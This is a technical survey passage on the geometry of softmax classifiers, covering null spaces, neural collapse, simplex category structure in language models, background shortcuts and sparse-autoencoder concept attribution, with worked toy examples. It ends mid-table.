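They also used only null-space directions to move latent vectors of sports cars towards the caption for jellyfish. With the image score fixed at 40°, the attribute score was 12.0° for ResNet-50 and 5.0° for DinoViT. A latent vector's content, as read through CLIP, can therefore change substantially while the logits stay the same.

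The comparison between networks is harder to interpret because their null spaces differ greatly in size. According to the supplement to *Make it SING*, DinoViT has 1,024 latent features. With 1,000 classes, its null space has only 24 dimensions if the weight matrix has full rank, compared with 1,048 for ResNet-50. Removing so few dimensions should change less, and a step confined to them has fewer ways to approach "jellyfish". The ratio of the two scores reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Comparing networks with null spaces of equal size would show how much of DinoViT's advantage comes from its training.

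The translation into CLIP raises a second difficulty because the linear map, like any probe, may give weight to a null-space direction only to cancel noise in other features. Setting that direction to zero would then shift the translation even if the direction carried no information about the class. On a validation set, the average cosine similarity between the translated vectors and the true CLIP vectors was 0.895, or an angle of about 27°. Comparing two translations cancels some of this error, and the ranking of the five networks stayed the same when Yadid and colleagues replaced CLIP with another model, but the map could still be using null-space directions to cancel noise. Computing activation patterns for those directions would test for this.

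A network may encode a property of porcupines in several directions and use only some of them for the decision, so information in the null space is not necessarily a flaw either.

### Categories as simplices in language models

A language model's output layer is also a softmax classifier. Many researchers have described the model's concepts as directions, such as one from male to female words. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a talk on their work that a linear direction can encode only a binary concept. It is unclear which direction would represent a category with members such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish.

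In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park and colleagues assign each member of a category its own vector, with a length as well as a direction. The category is the shape whose corners are these vectors. In simple cases, a category with k members forms a simplex, which has k corners and k − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four. Similarly, the class subspace for K classes has at most K − 1 dimensions.

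The theory also predicts that, in a hierarchy of concepts, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the differences between kinds of animal, so that a change from bird to mammal does not make the output more or less about animals. The toy classifier has this property, since the direction from cat to the average of the two dogs, (3, 0, −3), is perpendicular to the beagle-foxhound direction, (0, 2, 0). Park and colleagues tested the theory on two language models, Gemma and LLaMA-3, with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

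*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports the same geometry for languages. In models such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Both shapes are roughly perpendicular to the direction for the language family.

These shapes are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same orthogonality and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Simple geometry supports this objection, since any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3-8B's latent vectors, the cosine of the angle between two independent random vectors is typically about 1/64, so they are almost perpendicular. Random vectors of equal length therefore form nearly regular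 simplices. A convincing test has to show that real categories differ from arbitrary groups of words.

Unequal distances are more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, more similar languages lie closer together, a pattern that random vectors would not produce. Some categories may not form simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some concepts are inherently multi-dimensional. If a model arranged the seven days of the week in a circle, for example, they would occupy two dimensions, whereas a simplex with seven corners needs six. The number of classes therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of dimensions, and the number a network uses has to be measured.

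## How cross-entropy training shapes latent features

Training determines how many dimensions a classifier uses and how its classes are arranged in latent space. A softmax classifier is trained by lowering the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient has a simple form that shows which features gain weight and when they stop.

### The gradient of the loss

Writing out the softmax in −log p_t gives:

L = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

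The slope of the last term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. The first term adds −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. If y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, then:

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

If the toy photograph shows a beagle, this error is −0.30 for beagle, 0.26 for foxhound and 0.04 for cat. A training step raises the beagle logit and lowers the other two, mainly foxhound. The incorrect classes share the downward push in proportion to their probabilities, as in the weighted contrast, so with only two classes the incorrect one receives all of it.

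The same errors determine how the latent vector should change:

∂L/∂h = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)·w_k

In the toy classifier, the loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction (0.12, 0.56, −0.12). Training therefore pushes the encoder to increase the small-size feature almost five times as strongly as the dog-shape feature, because foxhound is the main competing class.

The gradient for w_k is the error times h, so over the training set the weight of class k on feature i changes in proportion to the sum of (y_k − p_k)·h_i. The weight rises if the feature's total over the examples of class k exceeds its total over all examples weighted by p_k. At the start of training, if the classes are balanced and every probability is 1/K, the average update to w_k is proportional to (μ_k − μ)/K, where μ_k is the mean latent vector of class k and μ is the mean over all examples. This difference is the covariance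 between latent vector and label that PLS uses, so a feature can gain weight just by correlating with the class.

The push weakens as predictions become confident. An example with p_t = 0.999 has an error of 0.001 on its correct class, about 1/300 of the error for the toy photograph. All features share this error, so they all stop growing at the same time, in whatever proportions they have reached.

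Those proportions favour features with large differences between classes. Suppose two features carry the same information about two classes, but one is always +2 or −2 and the other is always +1 or −1. If the encoder stays fixed and the final weights start at zero, every step changes the larger feature's weight twice as much, so it ends up with twice the weight and contributes four times as much to the margin. If the two features disagree on a new example, the prediction follows the larger one. In a full network the encoder also changes, so these ratios are only a guide.

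### The best features when labels depend weakly on the input

The gradient gives the direction of each step but not where training ends. Huang, Xu and colleagues, in *An Information Theoretic Interpretation to Deep Neural Networks*, derived the end point for problems in which the input carries only a little information about the class. Their analysis, presented in 2019, starts from a matrix with one row per class and one column per possible input:

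B(y, x) = (P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)) / √(P(x)P(y))

An entry is zero if that input and that class occur together exactly as often as chance would predict. The dependence is weak if the squares of all the entries add up to at most ε², for some small ε. In that case, with the best biases, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by approximately:

½ · (sum of the squared entries of B − VS)

Here S contains the latent features for every input and V contains the class weight vectors, both centred and scaled by the square roots of the frequencies. With k latent features, the product VS has rank at most k. By a standard theorem, the closest such matrix to B keeps only the k largest singular values of B. The best latent features are therefore the leading singular functions of the dependence between input and label. The first is the function of the input that correlates most strongly with some function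 of the label, and each later one has the strongest such correlation among functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

A small example shows how this ranks features. Suppose blurred photographs reveal only an animal's silhouette and its size, and the four combinations are equally common:

| Silhouette | Size | Beagle | Foxhound | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-like | Small | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
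| Dog-like | Large | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Cat-like | Small | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Cat-like | Large | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The first singular function is the silhouette. Its singular value is 0.20, which is the correlation between the silhouette and being a cat. The second is size, with a singular value of 0.14. A network with one latent feature does best by encoding the silhouette and ignoring size, which leaves it unable to tell the two breeds apart. A network with two latent features uses both. A third feature would add nothing, because K classes produce at most K − 1 singular values above zero.

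Huang and colleagues also connect this result to backpropagation. The best class weights for fixed latent features are a projection of those features through B, and the best features for fixed weights are a projection of the weights through B in the other direction. Alternating between these two steps is a standard way to compute singular vectors, and training does something similar when it updates the final layer and the layers below it.

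Huang and colleagues checked the result by training a network with a single latent feature on 100,000 samples from a random distribution with 8 inputs and 6 classes. The network could compute any function of its 8 inputs, up to shift and scale, and the learned feature and weights matched the theory. They acknowledge that a real architecture often cannot produce the ideal features, in which case training may learn features other than the singular functions.

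The assumption of weak dependence is a more serious restriction for image classifiers. If every image has exactly one correct label, the squared entries of B add up to K − 1, which is 9 for ten classes and 999 for ImageNet, too large for any small ε to bound. All K − 1 singular values then equal 1, so they give no ranking. The result suits problems with noisy labels, such as predicting a disease from a weak risk factor, but it does not show which features an ImageNet network should learn.

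### Neural collapse

Networks trained for a long time on clean labels approach an arrangement that treats all classes alike. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network classifies almost every training image correctly. They used three families of convolutional networks and seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with the same number of images in each class. In total they trained 480 networks, most of them to find good learning rates. The last layers approached four properties, which together make up neural collapse:

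- **Within-class collapse.** The latent vectors of all training images in a class converge to their class mean.
- **Equal spacing.** Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and form equal angles with each other.
- **Alignment.** Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its centred mean.
- **Nearest-mean decisions.** The network chooses the class whose mean is closest to h.

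The number of classes determines the angle. Let m_k be the centred class means, scaled to length 1. They add up to zero, so if every pair has the same cosine c, then:

0 = |Σ_k m_k|² = K + K(K − 1)·c

c = −1/(K − 1)

With two classes, the cosine is −1, so the means lie at opposite ends of one axis. With three, it is −0.5, and the means form the equilateral triangle that had no single best PLS axis. The cosine is −0.11 for 10 classes (an angle of about 96°) and −0.001 for 1,000 classes (about 90.06°).

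The test of equal spacing is the spread of the cosines, because any set of K equally long vectors that add up to zero has an average cosine of −1/(K − 1), whether or not they are equally spaced. Papyan and colleagues also measured the spread, which moved towards zero during training.

They also proved that two of the properties follow from the other two. Earlier work had shown that, for almost all separable data with fixed latent vectors, gradient descent on cross-entropy leads to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1 over each wrong class. If the latent vectors have collapsed and the class means are equally spaced, this classifier must have weights aligned with the means and assign each example to the class with the nearest mean.

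*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) explains the collapse and the equal spacing by leaving out the encoder and optimising the latent vectors directly, together with the final layer. For cross-entropy with weight decay, the paper proves that the loss is lowest only when the latent vectors have collapsed to equally spaced means. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss still decreases in some direction, so an optimiser that can escape such points reaches the collapsed arrangement.

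To test the theory in practice, Zhu and colleagues fixed the final layer to equally spaced vectors from the start and reduced the number of latent features to the number of classes. These changes cut the memory needed to train ResNet-18 by over 20% without hurting its performance on new images.

The theory treats latent vectors as free variables that don't depend on images, so it places beagle as far from foxhound as from truck. A real encoder has to compute h from pixels, and photographs of beagles and foxhounds have similar pixels. The theory therefore describes networks flexible enough to fit their training set almost perfectly.

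### Two consequences for explanations

Collapse removes the differences between images of the same class from the last hidden layer. If every beagle photograph in the training set has the same h, then each product w_ki·h_i is also the same for all of them. A beagle on a lawn and a beagle on a sofa get identical attributions for the latent features, and a probe on h can't distinguish the two backgrounds. Because the weights align with the centred means, the null-space part of h is also identical for every training image.

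*Variational Classification* (Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from the loss. The *expected* cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the true class probabilities, but a training set usually contains each image once, with one label. The loss on that image is lowest where the probability of its label is highest, which is the same point in latent space for every image of the class. Collapsing the images to that point discards information about how typical or ambiguous each one is, which the network would need to estimate its confidence.

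Dhuliawala and colleagues add a term to the loss that makes the latent vectors of each class follow a chosen distribution, such as a bell curve, instead of collapsing to a single point. They report similar accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities, which suggests that accurate classification does not require collapse.

A researcher who wants to explain differences within a class can also look at earlier layers. Some of these differences can remain even in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, collapse fixes only the average over the activation grid, so the heatmaps of two training images of the same class can still differ.

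The second consequence concerns the wrong classes. Let r be the length of each centred class mean, and let the weight vectors be c times these means. With biases that cancel the effect of the overall mean, a training image of class t has these logits, up to a shared constant:

z_t = c·r²

z_s = −c·r²/(K − 1), for every s ≠ t

The network gives all the wrong classes the same probability. With three classes (beagle, foxhound and cat) and c·r² = 4, a beagle photograph would have logits of 4, −2 and −2, and probabilities of 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025. The network would rate foxhound and cat as equally unlikely, although a person would find a foxhound much easier to mistake for a beagle.

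Every rival class then has the same weight, 1/(K − 1), in the weighted contrast, so the weighted contrast equals the mean contrast. For methods that are linear in the gradient, the mean contrast is a rescaled version of the target's own map, because the aligned weight vectors sum to zero.

On a fully collapsed training image, then, it doesn't matter whether an explanation uses the target logit, the mean contrast or the weighted contrast. If it uses a single foil, the choice of foil still matters, because w_t − w_s points in a different direction for each one. The margins over foxhound and cat are equally large, but different features can account for them.

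### Where the pattern breaks down

Both consequences are exact only for collapsed training images, but most explanations concern new images. Papyan and colleagues measured the first three properties only on training images. On test images, they measured how often the network chose a class other than the one with the nearest mean, and this rate fell towards zero. But an image can still lie far from its nearest mean. The final ImageNet networks classified only 50% to 64% of test images correctly, so a large share of test images must have been closest to the wrong mean.

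Wrong classes can have very different logits on such images. In Wang and Wang's photograph of a seabird, for example, two similar species shared over 95% of the probability. On that image, the weighted contrast differs greatly from the mean contrast. An experimenter who compared the two contrasts only on training images could wrongly conclude that they are interchangeable.

For many networks, training also ends before they collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) cites experiments on small image networks in which the variation within classes levelled off earlier than the other measures of collapse. When Papyan and colleagues kept training networks after the training error reached zero, test accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. However, two of the three ImageNet networks lost accuracy, by about 1.0 and 2.7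 points.

Unbalanced classes distort the spacing. Wu and Papyan review theoretical work on data with a group of common classes and a group of rare ones. If the imbalance is strong enough, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together, which researchers call minority collapse. Two rare diseases could then have almost the same weight vector, leaving little to explain in their pairwise contrast. Wrong labels also interfere, since networks that memorise them show weaker neural collapse.

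Equal spacing also requires at least K − 1 latent features for K classes, because K equally spaced class means span K − 1 dimensions. ResNet-18 has 512 latent features, too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, while ResNet-50 has 2,048, which is more than enough. Language models have far too few. For example, Llama 3 8B has 4,096 latent features and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

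Wu and Papyan tested how close language models come to collapse when none of the usual conditions hold. They trained transformers with 64 to 1,024 latent features on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the same context can have several continuations. For example, over half the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three-quarters of these continue with a comma. The best probability for the comma is therefore about 0.75, and the error p_k − y_k does not vanish on individual examples, however long training lasts.

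With larger models and longer training, variation within classes fell, the class means spread more evenly, and predictions more often matched the class with the nearest mean. However, the weight vectors did not become better aligned with the class means. In a language model, the average latent vector before a token can therefore point in a noticeably different direction from that token's weight vector, so researchers should not substitute one for the other.

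### When classes share dimensions

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, describe the arrangement that arises when there are too many classes for equal spacing. They fix all latent vectors and class weight vectors at length 1 and divide the logits by a constant called the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the best weight vectors form a softmax code, which maximizes the smallest distance between any one weight vector and the convex hull of the others. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

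Four classes in two dimensions form the corners of a square, so each class has two neighbours at 90° and one opposite at 180°. For a photograph of a cat whose features have fully collapsed, the two neighbouring classes would have a logit of 0 before scaling, and the opposite class would have a logit of −1. Because the wrong classes have different logits, the weighted contrast differs from the mean contrast even on training images.

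When the distances between class vectors are unequal, it can matter which class gets which vector. Jiang and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, often receive nearby vectors, and that forcing other assignments produced worse models. To check the geometry, they mainly used a ResNet-18 reduced to 10 latent features and trained on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes. At low temperatures, the weight vectors approached a softmax code.

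Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested directly whether the data determine the arrangement. In their artificial task, each input contains separate evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network has to squeeze this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together, trained networks from different random starts, and compared the angles between the class vectors across 45 pairs of networks for each condition. In the case they illustrate, seven classes share two dimensions:

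| Evidence for different classes | Resulting arrangement |
|---|---|
| Independent | Varies widely between networks |
| Correlated in pairs | Paired classes at right angles, the rest free |
| Correlated in a ring | Nearly the same in every network, apart from rotation |

One proposed explanation is that networks position classes whose evidence often occurs together so that they interfere as little as possible. When two classes' directions are at right angles, evidence for one adds nothing to the other's logit. Stronger correlations leave fewer arrangements that avoid interference, so different networks end up with the same one.

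Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers. For each network, they averaged the cosines between the class weight vectors, ignoring signs, and correlated the full set of cosines across networks with different random starts:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Average absolute cosine | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
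| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

With 10 classes and 10 dimensions, the average absolute cosine is close to the 0.11 of equally spaced vectors. With 100 classes and 100 dimensions, equal spacing would give 0.01. The measured 0.06 is closer to the 0.08 expected from random vectors, yet the high correlation across networks shows that the angles are far from random. Equal spacing was possible in these networks, but the learned arrangement reflects the images instead. Some of the change in the CIFAR-10 figures could come from the drop in accuracy, from 89% with 10 dimensions to 59% with 2. However, the cosines showed the same trend with ResNet-50, whose accuracy was more stable.

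For photographs, related classes such as cat and dog tend to have similar vectors, whereas the vectors of paired classes in the artificial task end up at right angles. Inputs in the artificial task contain evidence for both paired classes at once, and the network has to distinguish between them. Cats and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, but they share visual features such as fur, and their vectors are similar because both put weight on those features.

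Weight decay can leave even a wide network with too few dimensions to space its classes equally. Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 384 latent features on CIFAR-10 and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance. The count fell from 29 with weak weight decay to 6 with the strongest. Ten equally spaced class means need 9 dimensions, so strong weight decay prevented equal spacing here, even though it favours equal spacing in Zhu and colleagues' theory. The width of the last layer alone doesn't show how many dimensions are available to the classes.

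### Why the loss does not separate object from background

The arrangement of the classes reflects correlations in the data, including ones that people would consider irrelevant. Setpal and Liu show how this affects the background of a photograph. Without biases, each logit is the sum of its heatmap's cells, some on the object and some on the background:

z_k = Σ_object A_k + Σ_background A_k

Cross-entropy depends on the cells of A_k only through their sum, so its slope is the same for every cell, p_k − y_k. In a two-class problem, a margin of 4 gives a loss of 0.018 whether all of it comes from the object or 1 comes from the object and 3 from the background. If the background predicts the class in the training set, cross-entropy does not discourage the classifier from using it.

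The Waterbirds dataset shows this problem. Setpal and Liu fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a version in which every training image shows a waterbird in front of water or a landbird in front of land. The background accounted for 46% of the total absolute value of the model's ContrastiveCAMs on the test set. Accuracy was about 98% on test images with the same pairings as in training, but about 41% when the birds appeared on the opposite background. This is worse than guessing between the two classes, so the background often influenced the prediction more than the bird did.

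The accuracy figures are the stronger evidence because they come from changing the background itself. The 46% is only a rough measure, since a cell over the background can also contain information from the bird.

Setpal and Liu's remedy, context-regularised cross-entropy, changes the loss so that the background can't help. It needs a mask that marks the cells covering the object. With t as the correct class and C_(t,k) as the ContrastiveCAM for t against k, the loss on one image is:

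log Σ_k exp(−Σ_object C_(t,k) + Σ_background |C_(t,k)|)

Replacing the absolute value with −C_(t,k) would restore ordinary cross-entropy. With the absolute value, any background difference between the correct class and another class raises the loss, even one that favors the correct class. In the two-class example, the loss is still 0.018 for an object margin of 4 with no background contribution, but it is now 2.13 for an object margin of 1 with a background contribution of 3.

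The masks can come from an existing segmentation model and need not be exact. The network uses them only during training. With the standard 7 × 7 grid, the accuracies in percent were:

| Test images | Cross-entropy | Context-regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, familiar backgrounds | 98.7 | 94.4 |
| Waterbirds, opposite backgrounds | 41.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet, original backgrounds | 82.9 | 81.9 |
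| ImageNet, replaced backgrounds | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Four dog breeds, new backgrounds (hardest test) | 81.5 | 87.5 |

On Waterbirds, the background's share of the heatmap fell from 46% to 13%, partly because the loss penalises the same heatmap used to measure that share. The accuracy on changed backgrounds is independent evidence that the method works. With a finer 14 × 14 grid, accuracy on the opposite Waterbirds backgrounds rose to 79.1%.

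The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, which has far more classes. The network gained about 0.9 points on replaced backgrounds and lost about 1.1 on the original ones. Backgrounds can be useful evidence, so some loss on familiar images is expected. Even on Waterbirds, with the standard grid, a 21-point gap remained between familiar and opposite backgrounds, possibly because the encoder can carry background information into the cells that cover the bird, where the penalty does not apply.

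The new loss's advantage over other remedies is also uncertain in some cases. On the opposite Waterbirds backgrounds, it reached 73.3%, compared with 72.7% for Causal Feature Alignment, an earlier method that uses the same masks. This difference means little because the new loss's results had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. The gap was wider on ImageNet with replaced backgrounds, where the new loss reached 75.8% and Causal Feature Alignment 73.9%.

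Setpal and Liu suggest that older methods based on single-logit heatmaps perform poorly on ImageNet because a shift shared by all classes can change those maps without changing the prediction. On replaced backgrounds, two such methods scored slightly below ordinary cross-entropy on the 7 × 7 grid, but both scored above it on the 14 × 14 grid. The shared shift may contribute to the problem, but these results do not show that it is the cause.

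### Which of two correlated features a classifier adopts

In Waterbirds, bird and background predict the label equally well during training, so the network could have relied on either. Experiments from 2026 with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested which feature a classifier relies on when two features of a text predict the label. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish texts with code from English prose, then gave it Spanish prose and English texts with code. It sorted them by language and ignored the code.

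They repeated this with 37 features in 663 pairs, training on both possible ways of combining each pair. They assigned each feature a single strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how far the classifier's log-odds favour one feature over the other, much as chess ratings predict results. On held-out pairs, the strengths correctly predicted which feature the classifier favoured 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect them.

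For probes, a feature's strength closely followed the distance between the average activations of its two values. This is plausible because the first gradient steps favour the features with the largest differences between class means. The relation was much weaker for fine-tuned models, whose activations change during training. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it, but hardly affected a probe that averaged activations over the text.

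Assigning each feature a single strength did not explain every case. When one class contained confident, happy texts and the other contained hedged, sad texts, the fine-tuned model learned mood. When the experimenters paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. They could not explain such reversals, and they estimated about an 80% chance that their overall account is correct.

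All these contests have two classes and a single margin. With more classes, a different feature could win for each pair. For instance, a classifier might use language to separate one pair of classes and the presence of code to separate another. A single ranking of feature strengths would then leave out part of what the classifier had learned.

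## Breaking latent space into concepts that classes share

A network may use one feature to separate beagles from foxhounds and another to separate both from cats. The entries of the latent vector h often don't show this clearly, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Dictionary methods write each latent vector as a sum of learned elements, in the hope that each element corresponds to one property, such as long ears. If several classes share elements, a researcher can compare the classes element by element.

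### Two ways to learn a dictionary

Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from a matrix H with one row of activations per image or image crop. It looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is as close as possible to H in squared error:

H ≈ C·D

Each row of D is a dictionary element, a direction d_i in latent space. Each row of C lists the coefficients c_i, the amounts of each element in an image. Because no entry of D or C is negative, elements can only add activation, not cancel each other. The method therefore suits layers whose activations are never negative, such as those after a ReLU. For a new image, D stays fixed and a least-squares fit finds the coefficients.

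A sparse autoencoder usually has many more elements than h has entries, but only a few should be active at once. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on an aircraft classifier with 70 classes. Each cell of the classifier's last activation grid has 768 activations, and the dictionary has 8,192 elements. The method has three steps:

1. The encoder computes all the coefficients at once, c = ReLU(E·h + e), where E is a matrix and e a list of constants.
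2. The decoder adds up the elements to reconstruct the activations, ĥ = d_0 + Σ_i c_i·d_i, where d_0 is a constant vector.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero.

The common TopK variant has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input.

### From elements to logits

If the dictionary describes the last hidden layer, each logit splits into three parts:

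z_k = (b_k + w_k·d_0) + Σ_i c_i·(w_k·d_i) + w_k·(h − ĥ)

When a dictionary is learned from the layer that feeds the logits, the margin between classes a and b is the sum of a constant that is the same for every input, one contribution from each dictionary element, and an error term from whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Element i contributes c_i·(w_a − w_b)·d_i, where c_i is its coefficient, d_i is its direction, and w_a and w_b are the output weights of the two classes. An element from an earlier layer has no fixed weight on each logit, so researchers estimate its effect with gradients, or remove it and run the rest of the network.

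*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) multiplies the decoder and the final layer into a single table of the weights w_k·d_i. It tests only two-class tasks, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether a customer leaves a bank. Retraining the final layer on the reconstructed vectors hardly changed accuracy, which was 82.3% against the ordinary network's 82.4% on income, and 86.1% against 85.7% on customers.

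To name an element, they fit a simple rule to the training examples that activate it strongly. Three of the active elements for one person with a high predicted income were:

| Rule | Coefficient | Effect on low-income logit | Effect on high-income logit | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain above 22,587.5 | 4.87 | −2.94 | 2.10 | 5.04 |
| Capital gain above 22,588, capital loss at most 78 | 4.56 | 0.66 | 1.43 | 0.77 |
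| Age at most 24, at most 31 working hours | 5.16 | 1.38 | −0.39 | −1.78 |

The first two rules describe almost the same people, but one element pushes the two logits apart and the other raises both. The third rule does not fit this person, who is 48 and works 60 hours a week. It covers only 66% of the training examples that strongly activate its element. The names are approximate, although the contributions are exact for the combined network.

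### Three meanings of "class-correlated"

Researchers link an element to a class in at least three ways. They check whether it activates mostly on inputs from that class, whether it has a large weight on that class's logit, or whether removing it changes the prediction, which is the only one of the three that tests whether the classifier uses the element.

Suppose the toy classifier's dictionary consists of its three named features, and dog shape averages 1 on beagles and foxhounds and 0 on cats. For the example photograph, the criteria give:

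| Measure for dog shape | Beagle | Foxhound | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on the logit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability before removal | 0.703 | 0.259 | 0.039 |
| Probability after removal | 0.404 | 0.149 | 0.447 |

Dog shape is not a beagle element by the first criterion, since it fires just as strongly on foxhounds. A common shortcut assigns each element to the class for which its average activation is highest. If the foxhound average were 1.1, this rule would label dog shape "foxhound" and omit its role for beagles.

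By the second criterion, dog shape is the most important element for the beagle class. But adding the same amount to every class's weight for dog shape could reduce the beagle weight to 0, so the criterion needs to use differences between classes.

The result of the third criterion depends on the photograph. Removing dog shape changes the prediction to cat here, but in a photograph with no cat-like face, h = (1, 0.5, 0), the logits after removal would be 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the prediction would still be beagle.

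### How the criteria disagree in trained networks

Sharma examined eight elements of the aircraft dictionary, chosen because they looked interpretable. For three of them, the 50 image patches that activated most strongly all came from one class (the Boeing 737, the Dash 8 or the Boeing 747). Setting these elements to zero everywhere in the image lowered the correct logit by only 0.07, 0.15 and 0.24. Removing any one of the eight changed no predictions.

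Blurring the image around the same patches had a much larger effect. It lowered the correct logit by 4.5 on average and changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% when Sharma blurred random regions of the same size. For an element that fires on the fairings under the wings, blurring around its patches changed 54% of predictions, the most of any element, but removing the element lowered the correct logit by only 0.012, the least of any.

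This is probably because many elements represent the same part of the aircraft, so the others remain when one disappears. The dictionary reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations, which may mean that the sparsity penalty was weak and many elements were active together. Blurring a region also removes everything else in it. These results come from one network and eight hand-picked elements, but they show that an element can fire almost exclusively on one class and still contribute little to the decision.

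A single element can matter more when there are only ten classes. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-18 for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Most classes had one dominant element, and suppressing the "church" element reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero with little effect on the other classes. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, more classes shared elements and suppressing an element affected other classes more.

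Another element was active for both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing this "tower" element lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left accuracy on churches largely unchanged, probably because the network has other evidence for churches, such as stained glass. Suppressing it also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Average activation would have linked the element to both churches and petrol pumps, although the network depended on it mainly for petrol pumps.

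However, Flovik's edit also weakens any other element that uses the same latent features, because it shrinks every final-layer weight in proportion to the size of the targeted element's entry for that feature, regardless of sign. This could account for some of the side effects. Flovik also measures a class's dependence on an element by the edit strength that brings the class's logit to zero, but adding the same constant to every class's logit would change that strength without changing any predictions. In a vision transformer, the typical prediction changed well before the logit reached zero.

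For text, *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) compares five methods on seven language models. Two of the tasks are multi-class (news topics and tweet sentiment) and two are binary (film reviews and offensive language). The paper's own method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's labels from a subset of the autoencoder's elements. It also penalizes elements that are active on more than 10% of the texts in a batch.

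They measured how often removing an element changed the prediction, counting only texts in which the element was active. With many classes, an average over all texts would hide the effect of an element that matters for only one class.

| Method | Predictions changed by removing an active element | Predictions preserved by the full reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 2.0–16.0% | 88.9–98.5% |
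| ClassifSAE | 9.9–17.6% | 95.9–98.4% |
| HI-Concept | 7.3–33.8% | 98.3–99.7% |

The ranges cover the seven models. HI-Concept, an earlier method, includes an estimate of each element's effect in its training objective, so its strong results on this measure are unsurprising. Le Bail and colleagues found that ClassifSAE's elements activated on texts with more similar meanings. Even with only 20 elements per dictionary, removing an element usually did not change the label. The figures are averages over all four tasks, so they do not show whether the methods work better with two classes or with more.

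### Contrastive concept importance

Unlike the experiments above, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) directly measures which elements separate a chosen target class from a chosen foil, by attributing the margin to dictionary elements. The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and learned ten elements for each target class by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to activations from the penultimate layer.

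To explain one image, the method finds its coefficients, rebuilds the activations from the ten elements and writes the margin as a function of the coefficients. Integrated gradients then divides this margin among the elements, using a baseline with no elements present. If only averaging and a linear layer follow the activations, as in a standard ResNet-50, the score of element i is c_i·(w_a − w_b)·d_i. Positive scores favour the target and negative ones the foil. Averaging the scores over many images gives a profile of the boundary between two classes.

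The main example is beagle against English foxhound, a pair that the network often confuses. Element 9 ranked highly on an ordinary importance score for the beagle class but mattered much less for the margin between the two classes. Element 2 was more important for the margin than for the beagle logit alone, and its score was strongly negative. It counted towards foxhound even though it came from the beagle dictionary, so a list of important beagle concepts would have misrepresented its role.

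Splitting each score into its effects on the two logits shows how an element acts. The toy classifier has examples of all three patterns:

| Foil | Element | Effect on beagle logit | Effect on foil logit | Effect on margin | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
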